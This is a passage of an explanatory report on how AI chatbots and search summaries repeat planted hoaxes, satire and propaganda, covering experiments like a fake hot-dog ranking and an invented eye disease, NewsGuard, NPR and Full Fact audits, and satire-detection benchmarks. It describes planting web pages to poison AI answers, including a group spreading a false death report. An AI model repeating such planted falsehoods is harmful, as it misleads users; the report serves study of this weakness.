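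| Rabies deaths | By June 7, 2026 | By June 25, 2026 | DuckDuckGo's Search Assist | Yes, the answer included Kennedy's advice |

The third column gives the latest possible dates, except perhaps for the hot dog hoax. Nobody seems to have asked Search Assist about rabies every day from June 7, so it could have given the false answer for more than two weeks before a reporter noticed.

In two of the four cases, the system received an absurd detail and repeated it, so keeping more of the joke's context would not have been enough to prevent these errors. The Portal's software dates from 2023, and modern models might do better with the same text, but the rabies answer is from June 2026.

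Claude is the only system named in these reports as not repeating a hoax. It may have recognized that a self-published ranking was weak evidence, or it may never have seen the page. Gizmodo leaves open that Claude simply "didn't catch on as quickly". Differences in search can be large enough to explain such a result, since pages that Guerra and colleagues planted on an older site appeared about twice as often in Gemini's answers as in ChatGPT's. To tell the two explanations apart, Germain would have needed to give Claude the page's text and ask again.

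Other evidence makes it hard to divide chatbots into gullible and careful ones. ChatGPT repeated Germain's ranking, although its search feature had earlier identified the "Kyloren syndrome" paper as a parody. One of the five models available to DuckDuckGo was Claude Haiku 4.5, and if it wrote the rabies answer, Anthropic's models fall into both groups. Whether a chatbot is fooled may depend more on which pages the search finds and how the user phrases the question than on which company made the model.

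### Detection or debunking?

Most of the systems gave better answers later. The models may have become better at recognizing hoaxes, or their searches may only have started finding articles that explained the joke. The difference matters for breaking news because no debunking articles exist in the first hours of a new hoax.

The wording of the later hot-dog answers suggests that the AI systems recognized the hoax mainly because of articles about it. When Gizmodo pressed Google's AI Overview, it mentioned a "misinformation case" and a recent study in which somebody had tricked AI systems with fabricated blog posts. ChatGPT traced the claim to "a single misleading or humorous source" and linked to Germain's page and to follow-ups about it. A reader's comment under Schneier (2026), *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes an answer in which Grok called Germain the "self-proclaimed" champion and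 then described the whole experiment. All three answers contain facts about the experiment that a model couldn't have gotten from the original page.

Germain had also planted a second hoax, which received less attention. It ranked invented traffic police officers by their skill at hula-hooping. When the host of the *Scientific American* interview searched for the subject, after Germain's BBC story had come out, Google's AI Overview returned praise for a sergeant in Portland who supposedly directed traffic with hoops and an officer in Miami known as "The Spinner". Germain had put both hoaxes on the same website and their content was similar, so a real improvement in detecting such pages should have helped with both. The comparison is imperfect because nobody checked the two hoaxes on the same day, but it fits the idea that Google's answers improved only where there was enough coverage of the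 trick.

Publicity can also strengthen a hoax. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published her own article claiming to have won a later hot-dog contest, but the AI system she asked still named Germain as the champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because the BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article made clear that it was false. If he is right, debunking the hoax initially made the system more likely to repeat it.

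Bixonimania offers the best hint that a model actually detected a hoax. In March 2026, before Nature's article appeared and while both fake papers were still online, ChatGPT told the journal that the condition was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". But Tangermann reports that when the journal asked again a few days later, ChatGPT said the disease was real. This suggests that ChatGPT had some relevant knowledge but didn't apply it reliably.

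The companies credit better models. Google said Gemini's early answers reflected the performance of a previous model, and OpenAI said its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. Newer models may be better, but NDTV reports that the chatbots' answers began to change after Osmanovic Thunström posted about the experiment, so the change is weak evidence that they can detect hoaxes. DuckDuckGo's fix is even weaker evidence, because the company changed the answer after reporters pointed out the error.

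Researchers could separate the two explanations by planting pairs of similar hoaxes and debunking only one of each pair. If answers about both hoaxes improved, the cause would probably be a change in the model or the search system. If only the debunked hoax disappeared from answers, the cause would probably be the articles debunking it.

### How much can one hoax show?

These demonstrations each involve only one or two falsehoods, and none of the reports gives the number of times anyone asked each question. A news story would look the same whether a chatbot repeated the hot-dog ranking in one answer out of 20 or in every answer. Guerra and colleagues' much larger experiment is better evidence of how often such pages get through.

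Also, hardly anybody searches for these subjects. Gizmodo found that Google's data showed a flat line for searches about hot-dog-eating tech journalists. A critic could reasonably say that a search engine has little reason to prepare for such a question, and that no one suffers if it gets the answer wrong. Google made a similar defense of its advice to eat rocks.

That defense is weaker for two reasons. First, a hoax can lead people to search for its subject, as when people saw the name Edward Crabtree on X and then asked Grok about him. Second, companies use the same method on subjects that people already look up. Gizmodo describes AI answers that repeated a cannabis brand's claim that its gummies were "free from side effects", and answers about hair transplants and gold investments that came directly from press releases. Businesses made those claims to promote their own products, which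 is a more common motive than playing a practical joke.

A more serious problem is that the experiment had no control condition. Google's AI Overviews have confidently explained idioms that users had just made up, with no planted page to copy from. A chatbot might also have called bixonimania an intriguing and rare condition before Osmanovic Thunström published anything about it. Copilot's answer is vague enough to fit almost any disease. Gemini's mention of blue light is much stronger evidence that it drew on the planted pages, because that detail was part of the hoax. Asking the same questions before planting the pages would have removed the doubt about where the answers came from.

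Planted hoaxes test whether a system accepts false claims, but a proper test would also include equally obscure true claims, to check whether the system wrongly rejects them. Suppose a small town in South Dakota really had held a hot-dog contest for journalists, and only the winner had written about it. A system that rejected Germain's page because it was the only source would reject the true report too.

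None of the four cases compared a version with jokes to one without them, so bixonimania doesn't prove that chatbots miss references to Starfleet. A serious-looking version might have spread further, which would mean the clues had some effect. To find out, researchers would have to publish both versions and count the chatbot answers that each produced.

### The cost of leaving a fake online

A planted hoax can mislead people as well as machines. The first bixonimania paper stayed on the preprint server for almost two years, and Reuther (2026) asks in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers* whether its creators should have left it there. Leaving it up did produce a finding, since the paper that cited the hoax came out seven months after the preprint. But the finding was itself harmful, because a false disease entered a medical journal and three doctors lost a publication. The doctors were responsible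 for their references, but they had never agreed to take part in an experiment.

Osmanovic Thunström says her team consulted physicians and patients beforehand to make the project as harmless as possible. The invented symptoms were mild, which limited the danger. But someone with a real eye problem could have believed the chatbot's explanation and put off seeing a doctor, and the team had no way to find such a person.

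Germain was more careful than the r/poisonai members. He chose a silly subject, got permission from the real people he named and revealed the hoax within weeks. He told *Scientific American* that he had decided against claiming to be the best tech reporter because that might not have been ethical. The r/poisonai members spread a false report of a living person's death, and they have no plan to end their project and correct the record.

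Taking the page down doesn't fully undo a hoax, because other sites may have copied it and developers may already have included it in training data. Simply deleting the page can make things worse, because the clues that it was a hoax disappear while the copies remain. The preprint server replaced the fake paper with a notice that the content was fabricated, which leaves something accurate for a search engine to find. The Portal's deleted Glorbo article now survives only in an archive.

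These concerns also rule out the most useful experiment, which would be to post the name of an innocent or invented person after a shooting and see how chatbots handle it. The post would appear while families were looking for news and police were looking for a suspect, and even a brief test could send a crowd after somebody with the same name. Researchers can instead ask chatbots about falsehoods that other people have already spread, or give a model false text in a system closed to the public.

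## Audits of how often chatbots repeat false claims

The bixonimania and hot-dog hoaxes each tested chatbots with one invented story. Auditors instead ask several chatbots about a set of false claims and report how often the chatbots fail. Most of these claims are already spreading, so the auditors don't have to plant them. The best-known audits come from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites and tracks false claims online.

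### How an audit works

Auditors start by choosing claims they can show to be false. NewsGuard typically uses ten at a time and writes three prompts about each. A neutral prompt asks whether the claim is true, a leading prompt assumes it is true and asks for details, and a malicious prompt asks for text that would help spread it. In August 2025, one claim was that the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The Decoder quotes a neutral prompt that asked whether Grosu had done so. A leading version might ask why he said it, and a malicious one might request a news article about the insult.

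The auditors give every prompt to every chatbot and sort the answers into repetitions, debunks and non-responses, in which the chatbot declines to answer. NewsGuard's "fail rate" counts both repetitions and non-responses, so it can be much higher than the repetition rate. In June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) scored 330 answers from 11 chatbots. Of these, 94 repeated the false claim, 198 debunked it and 38 were non-responses. The repetition rate was 28% and the fail rate was 40%.

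A chatbot that writes a fake news story on request may just be following instructions, so malicious prompts don't really test whether a hoax can fool it. A chatbot that recognized every hoax could still fail a third of the prompts.

### NewsGuard's results

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard links the two changes, arguing that chatbots that used to decline questions about the news had started searching the web and drawing on unreliable pages. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, an analysis of 300 answers about the 2024 UK election, had earlier found that Google's Gemini often declined to answer.

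Debunks also became more common, rising from 51% of answers to 65%. A person asking about a false claim in 2025 was thus more likely than a year earlier to be misled, but also more likely to get a correction. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that web access and fewer refusals made chatbots more accurate on some prompts.

The fall in refusals can't easily explain the whole increase. In August 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts, and about 26% of those answers repeated the false claim. If they had answered the remaining prompts just as accurately, the overall repetition rate would have been 26%, not the 35% found in 2025. The prompts they refused may have been harder than the others, or the 2025 claims may have been more convincing.

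Perplexity doesn't fit NewsGuard's explanation very well. The company had built its product around web search before 2024, yet the chatbot debunked every claim in the August 2024 audit. In the audit a year later, it repeated nearly half the claims. Euronews (2025) notes that NewsGuard's report doesn't explain the decline.

The monthly results also make the annual comparison seem less reliable. The July figures in this table come from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

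| Audit | Chatbots | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The rate at which chatbots repeated false claims rose by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year. Some of the chatbots may have changed in that month, but the choice of claims probably mattered more. Each audit uses only ten claims, so two or three unusually persuasive ones can shift the result a lot. If NewsGuard had published its anniversary comparison a month earlier, it might have reported that chatbots had barely changed.

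The rankings of individual chatbots are based on even fewer answers. In August 2025, each chatbot received 30 prompts. Anthropic's Claude repeated false claims in three answers (10%), Gemini in five (17%), ChatGPT in 12 (40%) and Inflection's Pi in 17 (57%). The gap between Claude and Pi is unlikely to be due to chance, but Claude and Gemini differ by only two answers.

In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That rate is lower than in August 2025 but about the same as in June 2025, so it isn't clear evidence of improvement. NewsGuard tested the same chatbots on ten claims again in May 2026, but didn't include an overall rate in its public summary.

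English-language audits may also understate how often chatbots fail for many users who write in other languages. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) audited ten chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard. The fail rate, which includes non-responses, was above 50% in Russian and Chinese. The chatbots also produced more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English.

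### Chatbots, AI summaries and ordinary search

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, compares chatbots with search engines, which can also return hoaxes. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In mid-July they put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, for a total of 180 answers. NPR also collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, along with the AI summaries above the results on the first three.

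On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened with a correct yes or no, or challenged the false premise. The answer also had to analyze the claim or its sources accurately and reach the right conclusion. NPR classified answers that did only some of this as "muddled" and counted them as failures.

NPR used a more lenient standard to compare chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed only if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often, even though a single accurate link was enough for a search engine to pass, even if most people would have clicked on something else.

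The AI summaries did worse than both. They debunked most of the stories, but they were more likely than the ordinary results to leave a story unchallenged. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result rests on fewer than 15 answers. After NPR shared the failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, much as Google had done for searches about pizza and glue.

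Chatbots may do better than summaries partly because they can put more effort into each question. NPR didn't test this, but Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, has found that chatbots usually give better answers when users ask them to look at the evidence again.

Some failed answers contained useful warnings. A pro-Russian video impersonating the French magazine Le Point claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation from France or Ukraine. The caveat was correct, but many readers would have stopped before reaching it. Google objected to the scoring, saying that many responses scored as failures gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare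 and unrepresentative of normal use.

The sources a chatbot finds also seem to affect whether it repeats false claims. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in answers that succeeded. Those sources may have misled it, or it may have used them because little else was available. A working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers in data voids, where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

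The results may not apply to pranks. NewsGuard had already written a fact check on each of the 15 stories, and some were months old. A false name posted after a shooting is likely to have fewer websites supporting it, but it may also go uncontradicted for several hours.

### Before and after a fact check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, came closer to testing chatbots on claims that nobody had yet debunked. In February 2026 its reporters began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini neutral questions about claims just before publishing articles on them, and again afterwards. Other fact-checkers may have already covered some of the claims, but the chatbots couldn't copy Full Fact's own conclusions in the first round.

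In five months Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication and six afterwards. Several models often got the same claim wrong, which Full Fact counted as one error. Counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication, including 23 from Grok. Full Fact doesn't say how many claims it tested, so these counts don't give an error rate.

Pictures and videos accounted for 27 of the 33 errors. After a passenger was nearly sucked out of a window on a Ryanair flight, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model described an AI-generated image of the window as real. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. A model that couldn't open a link may have answered without access to the picture. It should have reported the problem, but its error wouldn't show that it was bad at recognizing fakes.

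One of the text errors came when Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. A Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but then claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

Publishing a fact check often helped, but not always. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture later got it right. Grok and a Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected other mistakes, so at least some of the improvement came from finding a debunk, as it seemed to with the hot-dog ranking. But two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real. Grok stopped attributing an invented remark to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

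Google said that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. The first point is reasonable, since two of the three models belonged to an older generation. The newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was involved in seven of the 33 errors, compared with 10 and 11 for the older two. Google's retest is less persuasive because it took place after Full Fact had published its articles and can't show what the website would have answered before then.

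### Satire and breaking news

Audits rarely include jokes, but one example comes from a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. When journalists asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it cited a satirical segment on Radio France as its source, according to Press Gazette. Its link went to a video from The Telegraph instead, so a user who clicked on it wouldn't have found the segment.

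For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to ordinary news questions, such as whether Turkey is in the European Union. About 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. A third had serious sourcing problems, and a fifth had major accuracy problems. The study had no separate category for satire, so it doesn't show how often assistants make the mistake seen in the Radio France case.

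The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes a ChatGPT answer from May 2025 that named Francis as the current pope after he had died, even though the source ChatGPT cited correctly identified Leo XIV as pope. The model had the right information but didn't use it, as in one of Grok's replies about Charlie Kirk's death.

Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian news site 1tv.ge about Musk using a Nazi salute, and wrongly concluded that, according to the site, he hadn't done so. A lack of coverage on one site proves very little, whereas the lack of coverage by any major outlet was good evidence that President Trump had not died of rabies. In the first minutes after a real attack, a system that reasoned like Perplexity would call accurate witness reports false because journalists hadn't yet reported the attack.

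NewsGuard's June 2025 audit included claims about two breaking stories, the Israel-Iran war and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers. The fail rate was 40% that month, compared with 25% in July. NewsGuard attributed the higher rate to fast-moving events, in which false claims spread before chatbots can find accurate reporting. This explanation is plausible, and it agrees with Guerra and colleagues' finding that planted claims about recent events were the most successful. But the difference between two months is weak evidence for it, because the claims also differed in other ways. A better test would be to ask chatbots about the same claim an hour, a day and a week after it appeared.

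### Who runs the audits

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It sells data about unreliable websites and false claims, AI companies are potential customers, and high failure rates make such data look more necessary. NewsGuard offered the full version of its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) to AI companies and an anonymized version to everybody else.

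NewsGuard publishes its method so anyone can repeat the test, which answers part of the concern. But NewsGuard still picks the ten claims, and the jump between July and August 2025 suggests how much that choice can matter. Results from other researchers are more reassuring. NPR scored the answers in its own test and found that chatbots failed about a quarter of the time, and it reports that Wack's audits found a similar range of failure rates. NPR's test was only partly independent, though, because it relied on NewsGuard for the false stories and the fact checks.

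Other auditors have interests too. Full Fact, a fact-checking organization, concluded that chatbots can't replace fact-checkers. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and the European Broadcasting Union is pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and digital services (EBU, 2025). The errors these auditors found may still be real, but their interests are a reason to examine how they chose their questions and defined failure.

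### What a failure rate means

NewsGuard's 35% repetition rate covers only claims that NewsGuard already knows to be false, and some of its prompts are designed to elicit them, so the rate doesn't measure how much of what chatbots say about the news is false. Chatbots with web search did much better on Suzgun and colleagues' questions, which came from genuine BBC reports. The two kinds of result can't be combined into an overall error rate because nobody knows what share of real questions concern hoaxes.

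Broader audits can produce higher or lower figures, depending on what they count. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* covers 12,542 answers from four chatbots to questions about politics, health, the economy and other subjects. It reports that 90% of answers about the US midterm elections were flawed, but this includes political bias and poor choice of sources. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% had at least one factual error. That is close to NewsGuard's 35%, but the 36% would include errors such as a wrong date, which NewsGuard's audit doesn't count.

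Full Fact's later project *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* put 22 factual and civic questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the main false claim behind the more sensitive questions, which covered subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They more often gave outdated information or described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. These long-running topics had plenty of official information, so they were probably much easier than a new hoax.

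The biggest gap in the audits is that they rarely test whether chatbots dismiss true claims as false. Because every claim in a NewsGuard audit is false, a program that answered "That's false" to every question would get a perfect score. The same program would have denied Kirk's death, an error for which NewsGuard criticized Grok and Perplexity. Full Fact's test did find one clear false dismissal, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact had published its article. But fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that turn out to be false or misleading, so their tests give chatbots few chances to make this error.

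As with planted hoaxes, the remedy is to include equally obscure true claims. Auditors would also need a way to score an answer that calls a claim unconfirmed. Under NPR's rules, an answer to a neutral question had to open with an accurate yes or no to count as a debunk. That rule is fair for a story that fact-checkers have already disproved, but it would penalize a chatbot for correctly saying, 20 minutes after an attack, that the police hadn't released the gunman's name.

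## Satire datasets and what language models score on them

Chatbot audits rarely include jokes, but researchers have been testing computer programs on satire since 2009. They use satire datasets, which are collections of articles, headlines or sentences, each labeled "satirical" or "genuine". The program picks a label for each item, and researchers count how often it is right. Because the datasets include genuine news, researchers can measure both false dismissals and false acceptances, which they can't do with NewsGuard's audits.

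### How researchers build them

Burfoot and Baldwin (2009), in *Automatic Satire Detection*, started with 4,000 genuine news agency articles. To find satire on similar subjects, they searched a dozen satire sites for people, institutions and events from those articles and collected 233 satirical articles. They deleted anything that revealed the source, such as The Onion's name, dates, editorial notes and headlines in capital letters.

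Their program gave each word a weight and added up the weights, ignoring word order. The best version also picked out the names in an article and counted the web pages that mentioned all of them, because jokes often put well-known people in unlikely combinations. This version caught 69 of the 100 satirical articles in the test set. Its precision was 94.5%, or about four false alarms among 1,495 genuine articles, and its F1 score was 0.80. The web check added only 0.01 to that score, a gain that could be due to chance. Most of the satire this version missed was subtle and required detailed knowledge of the people involved to recognize.

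A chatbot with live search could do the same check much better. But it would still have trouble with breaking news, because real events also bring together names that have never appeared on the same page before.

In *Fake News or Truth?*, Rubin, Conroy and colleagues (2016) collected 360 articles, half of them satirical. They matched most of the satire to genuine news on the same subject so that a program couldn't rely on the topic. For example, they paired a story about an invasive species called Homo sapiens meeting to discuss pine beetles with a Toronto Star report on a beetle found at an airport. Their best program used grammar, punctuation and absurdity to detect satire, with 90% precision, 84% recall and an F1 score of 0.87.

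Burfoot and Baldwin's program has a lower F1 score, but it would probably work better on a live information stream because it raises fewer false alarms. It wrongly flagged fewer than one in every 100 genuine articles, while the scores of Rubin and colleagues imply about nine. If only 5% of the articles in a stream were satire, the precision of Rubin and colleagues' program would drop from 90% to about 32%.

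Neither dataset contains hoaxes. Rubin told Western News (2017) that hoaxes, satire and journalistic fraud would each need their own algorithm. An article that isn't satire can still be false. A perfect satire detector could have labeled the article about Edward Crabtree, the invented hero of Bondi Beach, as genuine, because its author was imitating news and not joking.

A year later, Yang, Mukherjee and Gragut (2017), in *Satirical News Detection and Analysis using Attention Mechanism and Linguistic Features*, built a much larger dataset of 16,249 satirical and 168,780 genuine articles. Their neural network weighed each paragraph separately, because satirical cues often appear in only a few paragraphs while the rest read like ordinary news. It reached an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for a simple program that counted words and word pairs. If the cues are that concentrated, a search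 system that passes on only three short chunks of a page could easily miss them all.

Yang and colleagues took satire only from 14 websites that declare themselves satirical. They excluded sites that mix true, fake and satirical stories, because experts would have had to label every article. This was a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it left out the sites where readers and chatbots most need help.

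### Learning the outlet instead of the joke

All three datasets label articles by publisher, so everything from The Onion counts as satire and everything from The New York Times counts as genuine. This is quick and usually correct, but McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection* that a program can score well by learning to recognize The Onion's style, or just its name, without learning anything about satire. It may then fail on a satirical outlet that wasn't in its training data.

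Yang and colleagues had partly guarded against this by testing on satire sites that were absent from the training data. But they used the same genuine outlets, such as CNN and The Guardian, in both training and testing. McHardy and colleagues suspected that a program could learn to recognize those outlets' articles and label everything else satire. They couldn't check this because the published dataset doesn't list the publishers.

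*Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning* (Stöckl, 2018) measured how much a satire detector's accuracy depends on the outlet. On a random sample from about 60,000 articles, the program had a precision of 98.7% and a recall of 95.2%, for an F1 score of about 0.97. On outlets missing from the training data, the F1 score was only 0.76, which is closer to what a search engine could expect when a new humor site appears.

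McHardy and colleagues tried to train a program that couldn't use the outlet as a shortcut. They collected 9,643 satirical articles from 11 German-language sources and 320,219 genuine ones from four newspapers and magazines. They left the outlets' names in the text, where the word "Postillon" was the third most common in articles from the satire site Der Postillon. They then used a method called adversarial training, in which one part of a neural network tries to defeat another:

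1. A shared part of the network reads an article and turns it into a list of numbers.
2. One branch uses those numbers to predict whether the article is satire.
3. A second branch uses the same numbers to guess which of the 15 outlets published it.
4. Training adjusts each branch to make fewer mistakes at its own task.
5. Training also adjusts the shared part, but in a direction that helps the satire branch and hurts the outlet branch.

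The last step follows a short formula:

new weights = old weights − η × (satire gradient − λ × outlet gradient)

A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would increase an error. Subtracting the satire gradient therefore reduces mistakes about satire, while the minus sign in front of λ reverses the effect for outlets, increasing mistakes about them. η sets the size of each adjustment, and λ sets how strongly training hides the outlet.

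| Training | Satire F1 | Outlet F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.665 | 0.493 |
| Adversarial, λ = 0.2 | 0.660 | 0.395 |
| Adversarial, λ = 0.7 | 0.566 | 0 |

With λ at 0.2, the program detected satire almost as well as before. Its score for identifying the outlet fell nearly to 0.378, the score for always naming the most common newspaper, and it named that newspaper for 98% of articles. Higher values of λ made it worse at detecting satire too, which suggests that some cues indicate both that an article is satire and who published it.

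McHardy and colleagues also looked at which words the network weighted most. In one Postillon article, the ordinary version gave the most weight to "dpo", the site's parody of the German news agency dpa. The adversarial version ignored "dpo" and focused on the words for "series of murders", which isn't obviously an improvement, since genuine crime reports use them too. A more convincing example is an article claiming that politicians might let refugees bring their families only if mothers-in-law came along, where the adversarial version focused on the mention of mothers-in-law.

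The experiment shows that a program can detect some satire without identifying the outlet. It doesn't show that adversarial training helps with new outlets, because McHardy and colleagues split their articles at random, so every outlet could appear in both training and testing. Both the ordinary version and the λ = 0.2 version missed about half of the satire. The low outlet score doesn't prove that the information about the outlet was gone, and McHardy and colleagues cite a warning by Elazar and Goldberg against trusting this method blindly. The network may also have used length as a shortcut, since the satirical articles averaged 269 words and the genuine ones 663.

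The publisher is still a useful cue. According to *Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire* (2019), Facebook added a "Satire" label after platforms had wrongly flagged legitimate satire as misinformation. It applied the label to known satire publications and to anything a reasonable person would understand as irony or humor with a social message. Recognizing an outlet's style could even help with copied satire, because an Onion article keeps its style when it appears on a fracking company's website. It wouldn't help with basketball fans or Reddit commenters, who have no house style.

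### Changing one word

Comparing nearly identical headlines also avoids the publisher problem. *Reverse-Engineering Satire, or "Paper on Computational Humor Accepted Despite Making Serious Advances"* (West and Horvitz, 2019) introduced an online game in which players edited Onion headlines to make them look serious. Players earned more points for changing fewer words and for convincing other players that the result was real. In one headline, BP was ready to resume oil "spilling", and changing that word to "drilling" removed the joke.

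The game produced 2,801 edited versions of 1,191 headlines, and a third of the edits changed a single word. Of the 1,806 versions that at least two players rated, 654 were considered serious by a majority of their raters and 582 still satirical, while raters split evenly on the other 570. Among successful edits that replaced a single phrase, 89% replaced a noun phrase, often the last phrase in the headline. A system that shortens headlines could therefore cut off the part that makes them funny.

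West and Horvitz were studying humor and didn't report how well a program could tell the two versions apart. Their pairs would make a hard test, since both versions share a subject, a style and most of their words. But the edited headlines aren't true either. For example, one player took an Onion headline about General Motors reporting record sales of a new "disposable" car and changed "disposable" to "eco". Published as news, the edited headline would be a much more believable hoax than the original.

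### What the newest models score

In December 2025, *WISE* described satire detection with transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, as still in its early stages. Ten months later, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested models as recent as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

Smădu and colleagues began with 13,873 sentences from Romanian satirical and genuine news outlets. People had already labeled the sentences one by one, which reduces the publisher problem, and had replaced the names of people, places and organizations with tags. The researchers then used software to translate parts of each sentence into English, German, French or Italian. Many Romanians abroad mix languages this way, but the software produced some very unnatural sentences, so the researchers had people check 715 of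 the results and kept the best 391.

This table shows how often several models chose the right label. "Zero-shot" means a model received no examples of the task, and "fine-tuned" means the researchers trained it further on labeled sentences.

| Model | Original Romanian, zero-shot | Checked mixed-language set, zero-shot | Checked mixed-language set, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 42% | 69% |
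| Gemma 4 31B | 70% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 72% | 60% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | 61% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68% | 59% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 59% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Sol | Not tested | 57% | Not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not tested | 60% | Not tested |

These are poor scores. About 56% of the checked sentences were satirical, so a program that always answered "satire" would have come within a point of GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's GPT-6 models did no better than its older GPT-5. Google's Gemma models improved, from 42% for Gemma 3 27B to 62% for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, had the best zero-shot score, but its lead over GPT-5 was not statistically significant. All 391 sentences are variants of 50 originals, which is another reason not to rank models that differ by a few points.

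Some of the test may be close to impossible, however. One sentence labeled "satire" consists of a masked name and the word "contemplative". Nobody could recognize that as a joke without the rest of the article, and masking the names hides any absurdity that depends on who is involved. The people who checked the sentences could see the correct labels, so their work doesn't show how well a human would do. The scores are better evidence that single sentences often lack the necessary clues than that GPT-6 can't recognize satire.

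The errors on genuine sentences are more worrying. Without fine-tuning, the older Gemma 3 27B labeled 76% of the genuine Romanian sentences as satire, and the rate rose to 98% when software had translated random words. GPT-5 mini was much steadier, with false-alarm rates of 26 to 30% across the ways of mixing languages. But a search system with even that error rate would discard more than a quarter of the genuine reporting.

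Asking models to reason step by step raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on the checked set from 54% to 60%, but lowered the accuracy of RoLlama, a model adapted to Romanian, from 54% to 48%. In its written reasoning, RoLlama often treated everyday expressions as signs of satire. People who have just witnessed an attack also write informally, so a detector that makes this mistake could label their posts as jokes.

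Fine-tuning worked best. It cut the models' false-alarm rates to between 18 and 38% and raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on the checked set from 62% to 74%. But the training and test sentences came from the same collection, so Smădu and colleagues didn't show that the improvement would extend to other outlets.

### Can a model explain the joke?

A chatbot that can explain a joke is more useful than one that can only label it. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) tested how well models explain satire, using 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satire site. The models had to identify the real event, person or habit behind each article and explain how the joke worked. They could search the web.

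Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers from 1 to 5. With a basic prompt, four small downloadable models averaged between 1.7 and 2.0 for identifying the target of Betoota's satire. On a sample of 100 Betoota articles, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.5. Both scored at least 4.9 for their explanations.

The small models often repeated the article's invented characters and events as though they were real, instead of identifying the target. The task itself concerned satire, so presenting a text as a joke doesn't always stop a model from treating its contents as fact.

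The small models did better with a more detailed prompt, in which they had to identify the kind of narrator, what the narrator claimed, what the author really meant and how the difference created the joke. Llama 3.1 8B's average explanation score on Onion articles rose from 2.9 to 3.8. But a version without the literary vocabulary usually helped even more, so the benefit probably came from dividing the task into steps. The GPT models already scored so close to the maximum that they had little room to improve.

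The near-perfect explanation scores call for some caution because the grader had no verified answers to compare against and may have favored long, well-organized responses. Three people who also graded 50 of Llama's answers agreed well with one another about the target of the satire but poorly about the quality of the explanation. The large gap between the GPT models and the small ones in identifying targets is therefore more reliable.

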